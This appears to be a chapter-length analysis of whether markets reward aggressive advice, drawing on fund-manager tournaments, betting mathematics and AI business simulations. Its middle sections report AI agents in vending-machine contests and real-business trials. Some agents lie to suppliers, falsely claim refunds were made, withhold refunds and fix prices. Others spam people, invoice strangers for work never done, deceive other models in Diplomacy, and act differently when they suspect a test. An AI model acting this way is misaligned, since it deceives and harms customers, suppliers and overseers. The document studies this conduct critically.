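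In *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) examined 334 growth-oriented funds, treating each year up to 1991 as a separate tournament. They found that funds behind at mid-year raised their volatility over the rest of the year by more than funds that were ahead. They also found that the effect was much stronger in the last few years of the data, when the press paid more attention to rankings.

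Chevalier and Ellison (1997), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, used data from 1982 to 1992 to estimate how much new money a fund would attract at each level of performance. From this they worked out whether a fund with a given return so far would gain from more risk or less. They then compared the shares that funds held in September and December and found that risk had changed in the direction the incentives implied.

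Later studies disagreed about whether mid-year losers raise their risk. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the comparison of mid-year winners and losers with daily returns, which measure volatility far more precisely than monthly ones, and the effect disappeared. Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, also pointed out that sorting funds by their first-half returns partly sorts them by how much risk they were taking, and unusually high or low risk tends to return to normal by itself. After correcting for this, Schwarz found that losers did raise their risk.

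In daily data from 1999 to 2022, Chen and colleagues found that funds in the top fifth of their category at the end of June then cut risk relative to those in the middle, by 0.421 percentage points of annual volatility. Trailing funds cut theirs too, by 0.337 points. Funds with the biggest leads cut the most, which fits the idea that leaders protect what they have. The trailing funds' caution doesn't fit the simple theory. Chen and colleagues suggest that managers who are doing badly fear for their jobs, which would give them a reason to avoid coming last.

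There is fairly good evidence that leading funds play safe, but mixed evidence that losing funds gamble, and the average effect in the newest data is small. Investors don't seem to benefit when their funds take more risk. Huang, Sialm and Zhang's *Risk Shifting and Mutual Fund Performance* found that funds that increased their risk later performed worse than funds that kept it steady.

### What compounding does to gamblers

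Most clients carry their gains and losses from one contest to the next, which works against risky advice. Suppose a cautious advisor earns its client a sure 5 per cent per period, while a bold one offers an even chance of gaining 50 per cent or losing 35 per cent. The gamble has a higher average return, at 7.5 per cent. But one win and one loss multiply the client's capital by 1.5 × 0.65 = 0.975, so a client with ordinary luck loses about 1.3 per cent of their capital per period.

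After ten periods, the cautious client has 1.63 times its starting capital. A gambler with five wins and five losses has 0.88 times. A gambler needs at least six wins to be ahead of the cautious client, and the chance of that is

$$\frac{210+120+45+10+1}{1024} \approx 38\%.$$

Six wins give 2.03 times the starting capital and ten wins give 58 times, so gamblers fill the top of any ranking. Even with only ten gamblers among a thousand cautious clients, the chance that a gambler comes first is above 99 per cent. The share of gamblers who are ahead falls slowly, to 16 per cent after 50 periods and 7 per cent after 100. If each period is a year, a client would wait a long time for the ranking to become a good guide.

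In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much of one's capital to stake on a favourable gamble. The Kelly rule is to maximise the average *logarithm* of capital, which amounts to maximising long-run growth. A client that stakes a fraction $f$ on the gamble and puts the rest in the safe option should choose the $f$ that maximises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1.05+0.45f)+\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1.05-0.40f).$$

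Growth is highest, at 5.18 per cent per period, when the client stakes just under 15 per cent of their wealth. Staking more than about 29 per cent is worse than not gambling. With compounding, a moderately adventurous advisor therefore does better than a completely cautious one, and does worse only by taking risks that are large relative to the client's total wealth.

The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that if investors all save the same share of their wealth, one who follows the Kelly rule with correct beliefs eventually outgrows those who invest differently, and the others' share of the market shrinks towards zero. But in 2006 they showed that this result depends on the fixed saving rate. When investors also choose how much to save and can insure against every risk, their survival depends on how patient they are and how accurate their beliefs are. Their appetite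 for risk then has no effect on survival, because both cautious and daring investors can adjust their saving.

It also matters whether the gamblers win and lose together. If a thousand of them each toss a separate coin, most are behind after ten periods, but a few very large winners outweigh the many losers. On average the gamblers hold 2.06 times what they started with, compared with 1.63 times for the cautious clients. If they all bet on the same coin, they all get the same result, and the whole group has a 62 per cent chance of falling behind. Clients who get the same tip from the same AI model are closer to the second case.

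### Which contests are like which

Markets that end up with one dominant company, as social networks and online marketplaces often do, are similar to the 20-client example. Dozens of start-ups compete, nearly all fail, and an investor who backs many of them can afford the failures. A founder whose advisor recommends slow, solid growth may well end up with nothing, so bold advice should do well in these markets even if it is poor on average.

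Patent races are similar, since only the first inventor gets the patent and the others lose only what they spent on research. The usual textbook view, which Dekel and Scotchmer trace to the economist Jean Tirole, is that such races favour riskier research. How much risk a company should take depends on its other projects. A small biotech firm with a single drug has only one race to win. A large drug company that runs fifty projects and lives off the profits for decades can take a long shot on each of them, but if it bets its whole budget on one drug, a failure would reduce what it can invest in later projects.

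Wars usually have two sides, and when they are evenly matched, a riskier strategy does not by itself improve either side's chance of winning. The losing side, however, has a reason to gamble. George Downs and David Rocke argued in 1994 that a leader who expects to be removed after a defeat may prolong or escalate a losing war, because a worse defeat would leave that leader little worse off. They called this gambling for resurrection, after the bankers and managers who take wild risks to save a failing firm. The country suffers the additional losses, so an advisor loyal to the leader would recommend the gamble more readily than one loyal to the country.

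Most businesses, such as bakeries and machine-tool makers, need to cover their costs and reinvest. They gain nothing extra from being the most profitable of several thousand, and a bad enough year can close them for good. They do best with advice to take small risks at good odds and refuse large ones, which limits how widely risky advice can win on results. But clients may not choose advisors that way. Fund investors have good reason to want steady advice, because their savings compound, yet they send new money to whichever manager had the best returns last year. If businesses likewise choose AI advisors by looking at the most successful users, the advisors will be competing for first place even when their clients aren't.

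## What happens when AI models compete against one another

The evidence so far comes from mathematical theory, student volunteers and fund managers. AI models have also competed against one another, most extensively in a vending-machine simulation built by Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up. The models run the business themselves instead of advising an owner, so the results bear on advice only indirectly. They still allow a rough check on whether the models that behave aggressively are the ones that win.

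### A vending machine for a year

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year, starting with $500. It finds wholesalers, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. The location costs $2 a day, and a model that misses this fee more than ten days in a row loses the business. Some suppliers overcharge or try to swap the goods, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. A year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Under the model's instructions, only its bank balance at the end counts.

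The original *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) mostly tested endurance. It reported that every model had runs in which it forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or fell into irrelevant loops, and that models rarely recovered.

The Arena version puts several models' machines at the same location. The models can email each other, trade and send money, but Andon Labs scores each one on its own balance. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, the models know their rivals are AI systems, but human pseudonyms hide which model is which. Customers almost always buy the cheapest option, which makes price wars likely.

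"Aggressive" can describe quite different conduct in the Arena. A model that undercuts its neighbour puts pressure on a rival and saves customers money. One that lies to a supplier or withholds a refund shifts costs onto a third party. Models that form a price cartel go easy on their rivals at customers' expense, as the soft advisors to price-setting firms did.

### From Opus 4.6 to Fable 5

In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged a record $8,018 in the solo test, up from the $5,478 made by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It achieved this partly by deceiving suppliers and by telling a customer that it had processed a refund when it hadn't, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. One supplier cut its price by 40 per cent after the model falsely claimed to buy from nobody else, according to Claude World. In the Arena, Opus 4.6 recruited all three rivals into a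 price cartel.

This case fits the argument best, though it is hard to say how much the misconduct was worth. In its end-of-year review, the model estimated that it had saved hundreds of dollars by withholding refunds, while its lead over Gemini 3 Pro was more than $2,500. Lying to suppliers may have brought in more.

In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds much as its predecessor had. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) attributes this account to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was citing Andon Labs' results. Altman had an obvious interest in the story, but Andon Labs also reported in later posts that GPT-5.5 quoted real prices and refused to join cartels. GPT-5.5 did worse than Opus 4.7 when each ran without competitors, averaging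 $7,524 against $10,937, so greater general ability can't easily explain its win.

In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs reports that Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, still fixed prices, though less often than earlier Claude models. The company found none of their lying or power-seeking. Opus 4.8 also earned much less than Opus 4.7, but most of its failures came from incompetence rather than honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and often left its vending machine mostly empty. In the Arena, it priced Coke well above its neighbours and didn't lower the price even when sales stopped. It did better when Andon Labs reduced the amount of reasoning it could do, perhaps because long reasoning kept filling its working memory and forced it to discard details.

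Bargaining is the only area where honesty may have hurt Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 negotiated suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and inventing a competitor's quote is one way to get a lower price.

Claude Fable 5, which followed in June, behaved worse than Opus 4.8 and also lost to it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 was the only model to propose a cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. It finished last. In a separate set of simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten.

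### Broken truces

In July, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, competed against one another. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, waited for the others to agree and then charged $2.14.

Each seller is tempted to undercut the others. When all three charge $2.15, they split the customers equally and earn 65 cents a bottle. A seller that cuts its price to $2.14 earns 64 cents a bottle but makes nearly all the sales, which almost triples its profit until the others notice and cut their own prices.

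Opus 5 was less reliable still. It broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It refunded customers $8.54 across six Arena games, far less than GPT-5.6 Sol did. It also proposed price floors after identifying price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. Despite these tactics, Opus 5 finished second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200. A gap of $400 over six games is too small to show which of the top two played better.

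Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that Opus 5 finished with the highest balance, at $11,182, but that figure is its average from the solo test, where it had no rivals.

By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led the solo test with $15,515, more than $4,000 ahead of Opus 5. Andon Labs says that Astra never lied. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes the cheaper GPT-6 Sol as the first OpenAI model that the company has seen lie to suppliers. GPT-6 Sol also kept goods that nobody had charged it for and sold stock that it had promised to withdraw. It came second in the solo test and won three of four Arena games against Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's xAI.

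Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or plainly made a figure up. Opus 5.5 met that standard in one run. It was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused its request for $1.00, but it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00. The new supplier matched that price.

The table gives average solo balances, with Andon Labs' margins where its leaderboard shows them.

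| Model, 2026 | Solo balance | Arena | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $8,018 ± 1,367 | Organised a cartel of four | Lied to suppliers, withheld refunds |
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± 1,181 | Lost to GPT-5.5 | Much the same |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 ± 1,346 | Beat Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 | Honest quotes, no cartels |
| Opus 5 | $11,182 ± 2,094 | $7,000, second | Cartels, 11 broken truces, almost no refunds |
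| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± 1,338 | $7,400, first | Two broken truces, more refunds |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± 1,074 | Not in the September games | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530, first | Lied to suppliers, no cartels |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094, second | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds and cartels |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930, third | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |

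### What good conduct cost

Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. Opus 5.5 averaged $1,947 less in the solo test, but refusing to collude cannot explain that drop, because a model has no rivals to collude with there. The drop is also smaller than the $2,094 margin of error on Opus 5's average. In the Arena, where refusing to join a cartel could reduce earnings, Opus 5.5 made about $1,100 more than Opus 5 had, although it faced different opponents.

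The two GPT-6 models are a better comparison because they come from the same developer and generation. The honest one earned about $1,090 more than GPT-6 Sol, which lied. The honest model also cost $810 a year to run, against $104 for Sol, so its lead shrinks to about $380 after fees. An owner might reasonably choose Sol because it is so much cheaper, and its willingness to lie would then spread even though lying had earned nothing.

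In most of these comparisons, differences in ability outweigh the effect of conduct. Models that bargain well, keep the machine stocked and remember their orders make money whether or not they cheat. A cleaner test would give one model two sets of instructions, one that permits lying and one that forbids it, and run both against the same rivals. It would also need many more runs than the five or six Andon Labs usually does. If cheating earns an extra $500 a year, and the error margins are about $1,300, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference would take about 530 runs of each version if those margins are standard errors over five runs, or about 105 if they are the spread between individual runs.

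The newest solo results show that excessive caution can be expensive. In November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484 and Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元. Fable 5.2 placed orders too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid 40 per cent more for the same goods. It recognised that it was in a test, recalled the paper about it, and suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were traps. Its reluctance to take risks probably did lose money, though Andon Labs thinks this explains only part of the low score. This kind of restraint is separate from whether a model cheats its suppliers.

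### When betrayal pays

Breaking a truce is most advantageous when the victim has no time to respond. Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros examined this more directly in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), using the prisoner's dilemma, the kind of choice the two clickbait producers faced. With the usual scoring, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player nothing.

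Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played repeated matches against one another and against simple programs such as tit for tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the opponent's last move. Players that scored well got more copies in the next generation, so the tournaments imitated a market in which successful advisors gain clients.

Payne and Alloui-Cros varied the chance that a match would end after each move. Shorter matches favour defection against an opponent that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good. If each move has a 10 per cent chance of being the last, a player who always cooperates with this opponent can expect 30 points, and one who always defects can expect 14. If the chance is 75 per cent, the cooperator can expect 4 points and the defector 5.3.

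Google's Gemini models played ruthlessly, exploiting cooperative opponents and retaliating against those that defected. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which proved catastrophic against hostile opponents. Anthropic's Claude retaliated but was the most forgiving, and it went back to cooperating even after an opponent had exploited it. These results count against unconditional cooperation, but they don't show that ruthlessness wins in general. Advice to cooperate with those who cooperate and retaliate against those who don't works well whenever the parties expect to keep dealing with each other, and most company boards would consider it restrained.

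The board game Diplomacy is harsher. Seven players, each running a European power before the First World War, negotiate in private and then move at the same time. The first to control 18 of the map's 34 supply centres wins, and players don't have to deal with their allies after the game. Alex Duffy's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025), published online by Every, describes a series of games between AI models. OpenAI's o3 was the most successful, largely through deception. In one game it persuaded Claude Opus 4 to abandon an alliance with Gemini 2.5 Pro by promising a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow. It then eliminated Claude and won.

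Of all the contests between models, Diplomacy most clearly supports the argument that the market favours aggressive advice. It has a single winner and a definite end, which make betrayal worthwhile. Even here, though, a model's success may partly reflect its general ability. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a system that lets any language model play the game, found that larger models performed best. A strong model may both lie more convincingly and plan its moves better.

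### Real customers

Simulated suppliers and customers can't ruin anyone's reputation. Two companies have since let models deal with real people, with very different instructions.

Bottleneck Labs, in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), gave each of seven AI models $300 and a computer and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent so much unsolicited email that its providers blocked it. It then invoiced strangers for over $12,000 for work it had never done. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers from an online forum and spammed them until one recipient complained in public. Together the seven models earned nothing and spent nearly $3,200, mostly on computing.

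Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an earlier 24-hour trial that ended in much the same way. In that trial, the model took over a working phone app, lied and spammed, and finished with five more users and no new revenue.

These trials show that crude cost-shifting can provoke a quick response from outsiders. They are weaker evidence that it is unprofitable. Bottleneck Labs voided every invoice immediately, so nobody knows how many recipients would have paid. Most of the seven models were also idle for most of the three days, which would have limited their earnings from honest work too.

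Andon Labs began a more orderly test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, on 30 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. The rules banned cold outreach and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
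| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Faisal (2026) reports that all 15 businesses lost money. Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, asked for human help 21 times, and turned away customers who were willing to pay because it read the delivery rule too strictly. Fable 5.2 found nearly all the buyers but spent too much to reach them. Its service printing funeral programmes took $338 from two sales and still lost $503.

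Astra's restraint won because every venture on offer lost money and the test stopped after three days. Fable 5.2 might have overtaken it in a longer test, since its service gained four customers in the first few days. The test also gives little evidence that dishonesty is profitable. Gemini 4 Neon, which twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have, came last. Fable 5.2 refused to give a false birth date. However, there were only 12 sales in total, so a few more customers could have changed the order.

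### Acting and advising

All these models made their own decisions, and most operated under weak rules. In the Arena, models can report each other for unfair behaviour, but Opus 4.8 concluded that coordinating prices wasn't against the rules and did so. When it did turn down a cartel, the risk of punishment seemed to matter more than any objection to the idea. Stricter enforcement might therefore have changed its conduct and perhaps the ranking.

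Models also behave differently when they suspect they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customer was simulated, whereas similar suspicion seems to have made Fable 5.2 timid. This makes it hard to predict how either would run a real shop.

An advisor can only recommend tactics, and a person decides whether to use them. To get the cheaper sodas, Opus 5.5 would have had to advise the owner to tell a wholesaler about a price the owner had never paid. Plenty of owners would agree, since bluffing about other offers is common in bargaining. Far fewer would agree to join a price cartel, which can lead to prison in the United States. Human review would probably stop the worst conduct in these simulations more often than the small lies, so an aggressive advisor would likely deliver less of an advantage than an aggressive agent gains.

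That protection weakens when a client sets a profit target and lets the model handle the details. Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easily others could detect an act than on how much harm it would do. An owner who hired the model would see a bank balance at the end of the year, but would have to read through a log of several thousand messages to find out how the model had earned the money.

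## How many outcomes a client needs to tell advisors apart

Strategic advice produces few results, and luck affects each one, so a client can follow the worse of two advisors for years without noticing. A vending machine's owner, by contrast, gets a sales figure every day.

### The arithmetic

Suppose every decision either succeeds or fails, and that decisions succeed with probability $p_1$ under one advisor and $p_2$ under the other. To tell the two apart, a client needs roughly this many decisions from each:

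$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 allows a 5 per cent chance of seeing a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. Researchers commonly use both standards. If the success rates are 55 and 50 per cent, the client needs

$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times (0.2475+0.25)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}560$$

decisions from each advisor. Halving the gap between two advisors roughly quadruples the number.

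Companies make far fewer big decisions than that. More than three-quarters of executives make one each quarter, according to a survey by the Economist Intelligence Unit for the accounting firm PwC (HRreview, *Executives making big decisions on ‘gut instinct’ rather than on data*). The table is based on the assumption that a company makes four a year and gives two to each advisor.

| True success rates | Decisions per advisor at the usual standards | Years needed | Decisions per advisor to pick the better one 80% of the time |
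|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | 1,560 | 780 | 140 |
| 60% and 50% | 385 | 190 | 35 |
| 70% and 50% | 90 | 45 | 8 |

The last column uses a lower standard of evidence than a scientific paper would, because a client has to choose an advisor and can go with whichever has the better record so far. That takes less than a tenth of the data, but 35 decisions from each of two advisors would still take the company more than 17 years.

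Governments have even fewer outcomes by which to judge advisors when the decision concerns war. The International Crisis Behavior project counts 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021, in which states were involved 1,131 times. That is about 11 involvements a year worldwide, or one every 18 years for each of today's states if they were spread evenly. The United States uses force unusually often, and researchers at Tufts University count 392 American military interventions (Responsible Statecraft, 2022). That entire record would be just enough to give only one advisor the 385 trials in the table's middle row, assuming historians could agree on which interventions succeeded.

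AI advisors are also replaced often, which limits how many outcomes a client can see from each one. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Opus 4.1 as retired in August 2026, a year after its release, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as retired in November after fourteen months. Claude Opus 4.5 retires in January 2027, and five newer versions of Opus have appeared since its release. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, according to a schedule quoted in *Clarification needed*, a thread on its developer forum. A company that makes one big decision a quarter sees four or five results from a model before it is retired. A client can learn something about a new version from its predecessor's record, but not always much. Claude Opus 4.8 came out six weeks after Opus 4.7 and earned far less in the vending-machine test.

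If a client sees four results from each of two advisors, whose true success rates are 60 and 50 per cent, the better advisor has the better record 48 per cent of the time. The two tie 26 per cent of the time, and the worse advisor is ahead the other 26 per cent. If a thousand clients each made this comparison and tossed a coin over ties, about 610 would choose the better advisor and 390 the worse. The market as a whole can therefore drift towards better advice even though hardly any client has good grounds for choosing, but it drifts slowly because so many clients choose the worse advisor.

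High-variance advice makes advisors even harder to compare. Suppose clients measure results in money instead of counting successes, and one advisor's results are half a unit worse on average. If both advisors' results have a standard deviation of 1, a client needs about 63 decisions from each to detect the gap at the usual standards. If the worse advisor's results have a standard deviation of 2, the client needs 157 from each, so a bad advisor who also takes more risk keeps clients longer.

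### Keeping winners or dropping losers

Clients can unintentionally favour one type of advisor over another even when both are equally good on average. The cautious and bold advisors from the 20-client contest both have results that average zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 respectively. If clients start with 1,000 of each, how many of each type remain depends entirely on the rule clients use to decide whom to keep.

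| Clients keep an advisor whose result is | Cautious advisors kept each time | Bold advisors kept each time | Cautious left after three reviews | Bold left after three reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above +1 | 16% | 31% | 4 | 29 |
| above 0 | 50% | 50% | 125 | 125 |
| above −1 | 84% | 69% | 596 | 331 |

Clients can end up favouring bold or cautious advisors without expressing any view about risk. Those who keep only strong performers are left with seven bold advisors for every cautious one, while those who drop only failures are left with almost two cautious advisors for every bold one.

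Real clients often use different rules for hiring and firing. The fund-manager evidence showed that mutual-fund investors put new money into the top performers but mostly leave old money where it is. Hiring then works like the top row of the table, and firing works like a weaker version of the bottom row. The balance between hiring and firing depends on how much business comes from first-time clients, and a young, growing market like the one for AI advice has many of them. Clients must also choose again when a developer is about to retire their model, though they may just accept the replacement it recommends.

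This changes the second step in the argument, which required clients to notice that aggressive advice wins. Clients who mistake luck for skill can still select for high-variance advice if they hire from the top of a ranking. Their mistake doesn't by itself favour advisors who press rivals harder or shift costs onto others.

### How pension funds choose managers

Even pension funds, which employ professionals, pay consultants and see returns every month, seem to have trouble telling investment managers apart. *The Selection and Termination of Investment Managers by Plan Sponsors* (Goyal and Wahal, 2008) covers the hiring and firing decisions of 3,400 plan sponsors, the employers and public bodies that run such funds, between 1994 and 2003. Sponsors hired managers who had recently beaten the market by a wide margin, but those managers no longer beat it after being hired. Sponsors that replaced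 a manager would have done about as well by keeping the one they fired.

In Goyal and Wahal's study, as quoted by NAPA, an association of retirement-plan advisors, newly hired managers had beaten their benchmarks by 11.55 per cent over the three years before a switch, and the managers they replaced had done so by 2.03 per cent. Over the next three years the fired managers did better than the hired ones by 1.03 points, a gap too small for Goyal and Wahal to count as a real difference. The earlier lead of more than nine points was therefore almost useless for predicting later performance.

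Other evidence reflects less well on the sponsors. According to Institutional Investor, Stewart and three colleagues studied institutional money managers from 1985 to 2000 and found that the previous year's top performers attracted almost twice as much new money as the poor performers. The top performers then trailed the poor performers by 3.2 percentage points in the first year.

*Choosing Investment Managers* (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, 2023) improved on the earlier method by identifying the managers each sponsor could have hired instead. It covered 5,245 decisions by 1,336 American sponsors from 2002 to 2017. For each decision, about a hundred managers typically offered the right kind of investment. A manager at the 75th percentile of past performance was about 29 per cent more likely to be hired than one at the 25th. A personal or professional connection to the sponsor raised the odds by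 18 per cent, and a strong connection raised them by 69 per cent. But over three years the chosen managers earned 0.93 per cent less than those passed over, and connected managers did no better than unconnected ones. Public pension systems accounted for the entire shortfall.

Fund managers may be unusually hard to tell apart. Thousands of skilled people compete to find the same mispriced shares, so the real differences between them are probably small, well below the 70-to-50 gap in the table. AI advisors could differ more, at least while some models are plainly more capable than others. But pension funds also have advantages that most clients of strategic advice lack, above all an agreed benchmark and a monthly score.

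### Banks that close the deal

Takeovers are closer to the decisions at issue here, since a company makes few of them and each can be ruinous. *Investment bank market share, contingent fee payments, and the performance of acquiring firms* (Rau, 2000) examined which investment banks won the work of advising buyers between 1980 and 1994. A bank's market share rose with the percentage of its past deals that went through. It was unrelated to how well the bank's previous clients had done after buying, whether Rau looked back one year or ten.

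In tender offers, where the buyer appeals directly to the target's shareholders, the leading banks earned 73 per cent of their fees only if the deal closed. Buyers who paid a larger share of the fee this way had worse returns over the following year. Rau found no such pattern in negotiated mergers, where less of the fee depended on completion. The link in tender offers may partly arise because buyers offer bigger success fees for deals that were doubtful to begin with.

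One way to get a deal done is to pay more for it. Robert Campeau, a Canadian property developer, raised his bid for Federated Department Stores by $500 million partly on his bankers' advice, and the combined business was bankrupt within two years. In the tender offers Rau studied, clients of the leading banks paid a median premium of 56 per cent over the target's earlier share price, compared with 38 per cent for clients of the smallest banks. But the sample included only 30 deals by the smallest banks, and the difference disappeared once Rau allowed for other features of the deals.

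The evidence from acquisitions is more troubling for the market in AI advice than the pension evidence. Pension funds at least reward something they want, even if past returns are a poor guide to it. Companies buying other companies appear to reward banks for completing deals, which clients can observe within months, and to ignore whether the deals were wise, which takes years to find out. A bank that persuades a client to abandon a bad bid after it has been announced lowers its own completion rate. However, a board that has already decided to buy may be hiring a bank only to execute the purchase, and would then be right to judge it on execution. Clients who consult an AI advisor only after deciding what to do would judge it in much the same way.

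### Records that hide the risk

So far the records have been honest but noisy. Foster and Young (2008), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, showed how easily a fund manager with no skill can produce a good one. Suppose the manager wants to beat safe government bonds by 5 per cent a year. Each year the manager stakes the whole fund on a bet at fair odds that wins 5 per cent 20 times out of 21 and loses everything the other time. The average gain is nothing, since $\tfrac{20}{21} \times 1.05 = 1$. Yet the chance of five perfect years in a row is

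$$\left(\tfrac{20}{21}\right)^5 \approx 78\%,$$

and the chance of ten is 61 per cent. Investors who see only the returns will take most such managers for skilled ones and pay them accordingly.

More elaborate pay contracts don't solve the problem. In their later paper, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, Foster and Young found that unskilled managers could still profit if bonuses were delayed and clawed back after losses. They proved that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones using returns alone, so investors need to know what the manager is holding. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* likewise identifies strategies with very rare, very large losses as especially good at making luck look like skill.

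An AI advisor can build a record like this without deceiving anyone. It might tell a manufacturer to drop its backup supplier, run down its cash reserves and skip the more expensive insurance. Each recommendation saves money almost every year. The advisor looks cautious as well as profitable because its results barely vary until the year the main supplier's factory burns down. Until then, clients who would reject an openly bold advisor, but who drop advisors only after they fail, will keep this one.

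A client of an AI advisor has an advantage over an investor in a hedge fund because it sees the recommendation itself. A board that reads "cancel the insurance" can work out where the savings come from, and it can ask a second model the same question or ask the first what could go wrong. Foster and Young's result rules out judging by returns alone, but a client who reads the advice can judge that too. This protection is weaker when a model makes thousands of linked choices that nobody reads.

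### Failures nobody sees

Clients also learn from other people's results, but they hear more about successes than failures. Companies with unsuccessful strategies go out of business or change course, so information about those strategies becomes scarce, as the organisational researcher Jerker Denrell explained in an account published by Stanford GSB (2004). Similarly, companies promote managers whose risks paid off, so ambitious juniors who imitate senior managers may be copying gambles that ended other people's careers.

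Suppose that any client of the same cautious and bold advisors goes bust and drops out of sight if its result is below −1. The cautious advisor's surviving clients average 0.29 and the bold advisor's average 1.02, although the average across all clients is zero for both advisors. If the bold advisor's true average were −0.5 instead, its surviving clients would still average 0.79, and an observer who sees only the survivors would conclude that bold advice is clearly better.

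Denrell argued that statisticians could correct for missing data if that were the only difficulty, but people misjudge strategies even when they know as much about the failures as about the successes. Vendors of AI advice have little reason to help, and their case studies will feature clients who did well. A model that learned about strategy largely from business books and the business press probably has the same bias, unless its developer took steps against it.

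### Ways to learn faster

A single client has too few results to tell advisors apart, but a vendor can pool results from many clients. One with a thousand clients, each making four big decisions a year, would collect 1,560 outcomes in under five months. Pooling would also make failures visible again, as long as somebody records the clients who went bust.

Unfortunately, a thousand clients of the same model aren't a thousand independent trials. They get similar advice and tend to be right or wrong together. When $m$ results have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, they carry as much information as

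$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.05, a thousand results count as about 20. Comparing advisors with success rates of 60 and 50 per cent would then take about five years of quarterly results, and 55 against 50 would take 20. That is still far better than 190 and 780. Shocks that hit everybody, such as a recession, do less damage to the comparison because they affect both advisors' clients alike.

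Clients who choose a bold advisor may already be bolder than other clients, or in worse trouble, so differences in their results may not come from the advice. Assigning advisors at random would fix this. A company with many branches could give one model to a randomly chosen half of them and another model to the rest, but companies would probably be less willing to choose an advisor at random for a merger.

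With benchmarks and simulations, a developer doesn't have to wait for real outcomes and can run a model through the same invented crisis a thousand times. But the vending-machine tests had wide error margins, because each model played only a handful of games. A larger problem is that a model that does well against simulated rivals may not do well against real ones, particularly if it can distinguish the two. Replaying a company's own past decisions is more realistic, but a model's training data may include how a famous merger turned out.

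A client could also ask for specific forecasts as well as a yes or no. An advisor that recommends a price cut can predict whether the main competitor will follow within a month, how many customers will switch and what will happen to the margin. With twenty such forecasts per decision, a company making four decisions a year would have 80 results to score, though forecasting well is only part of giving good advice.

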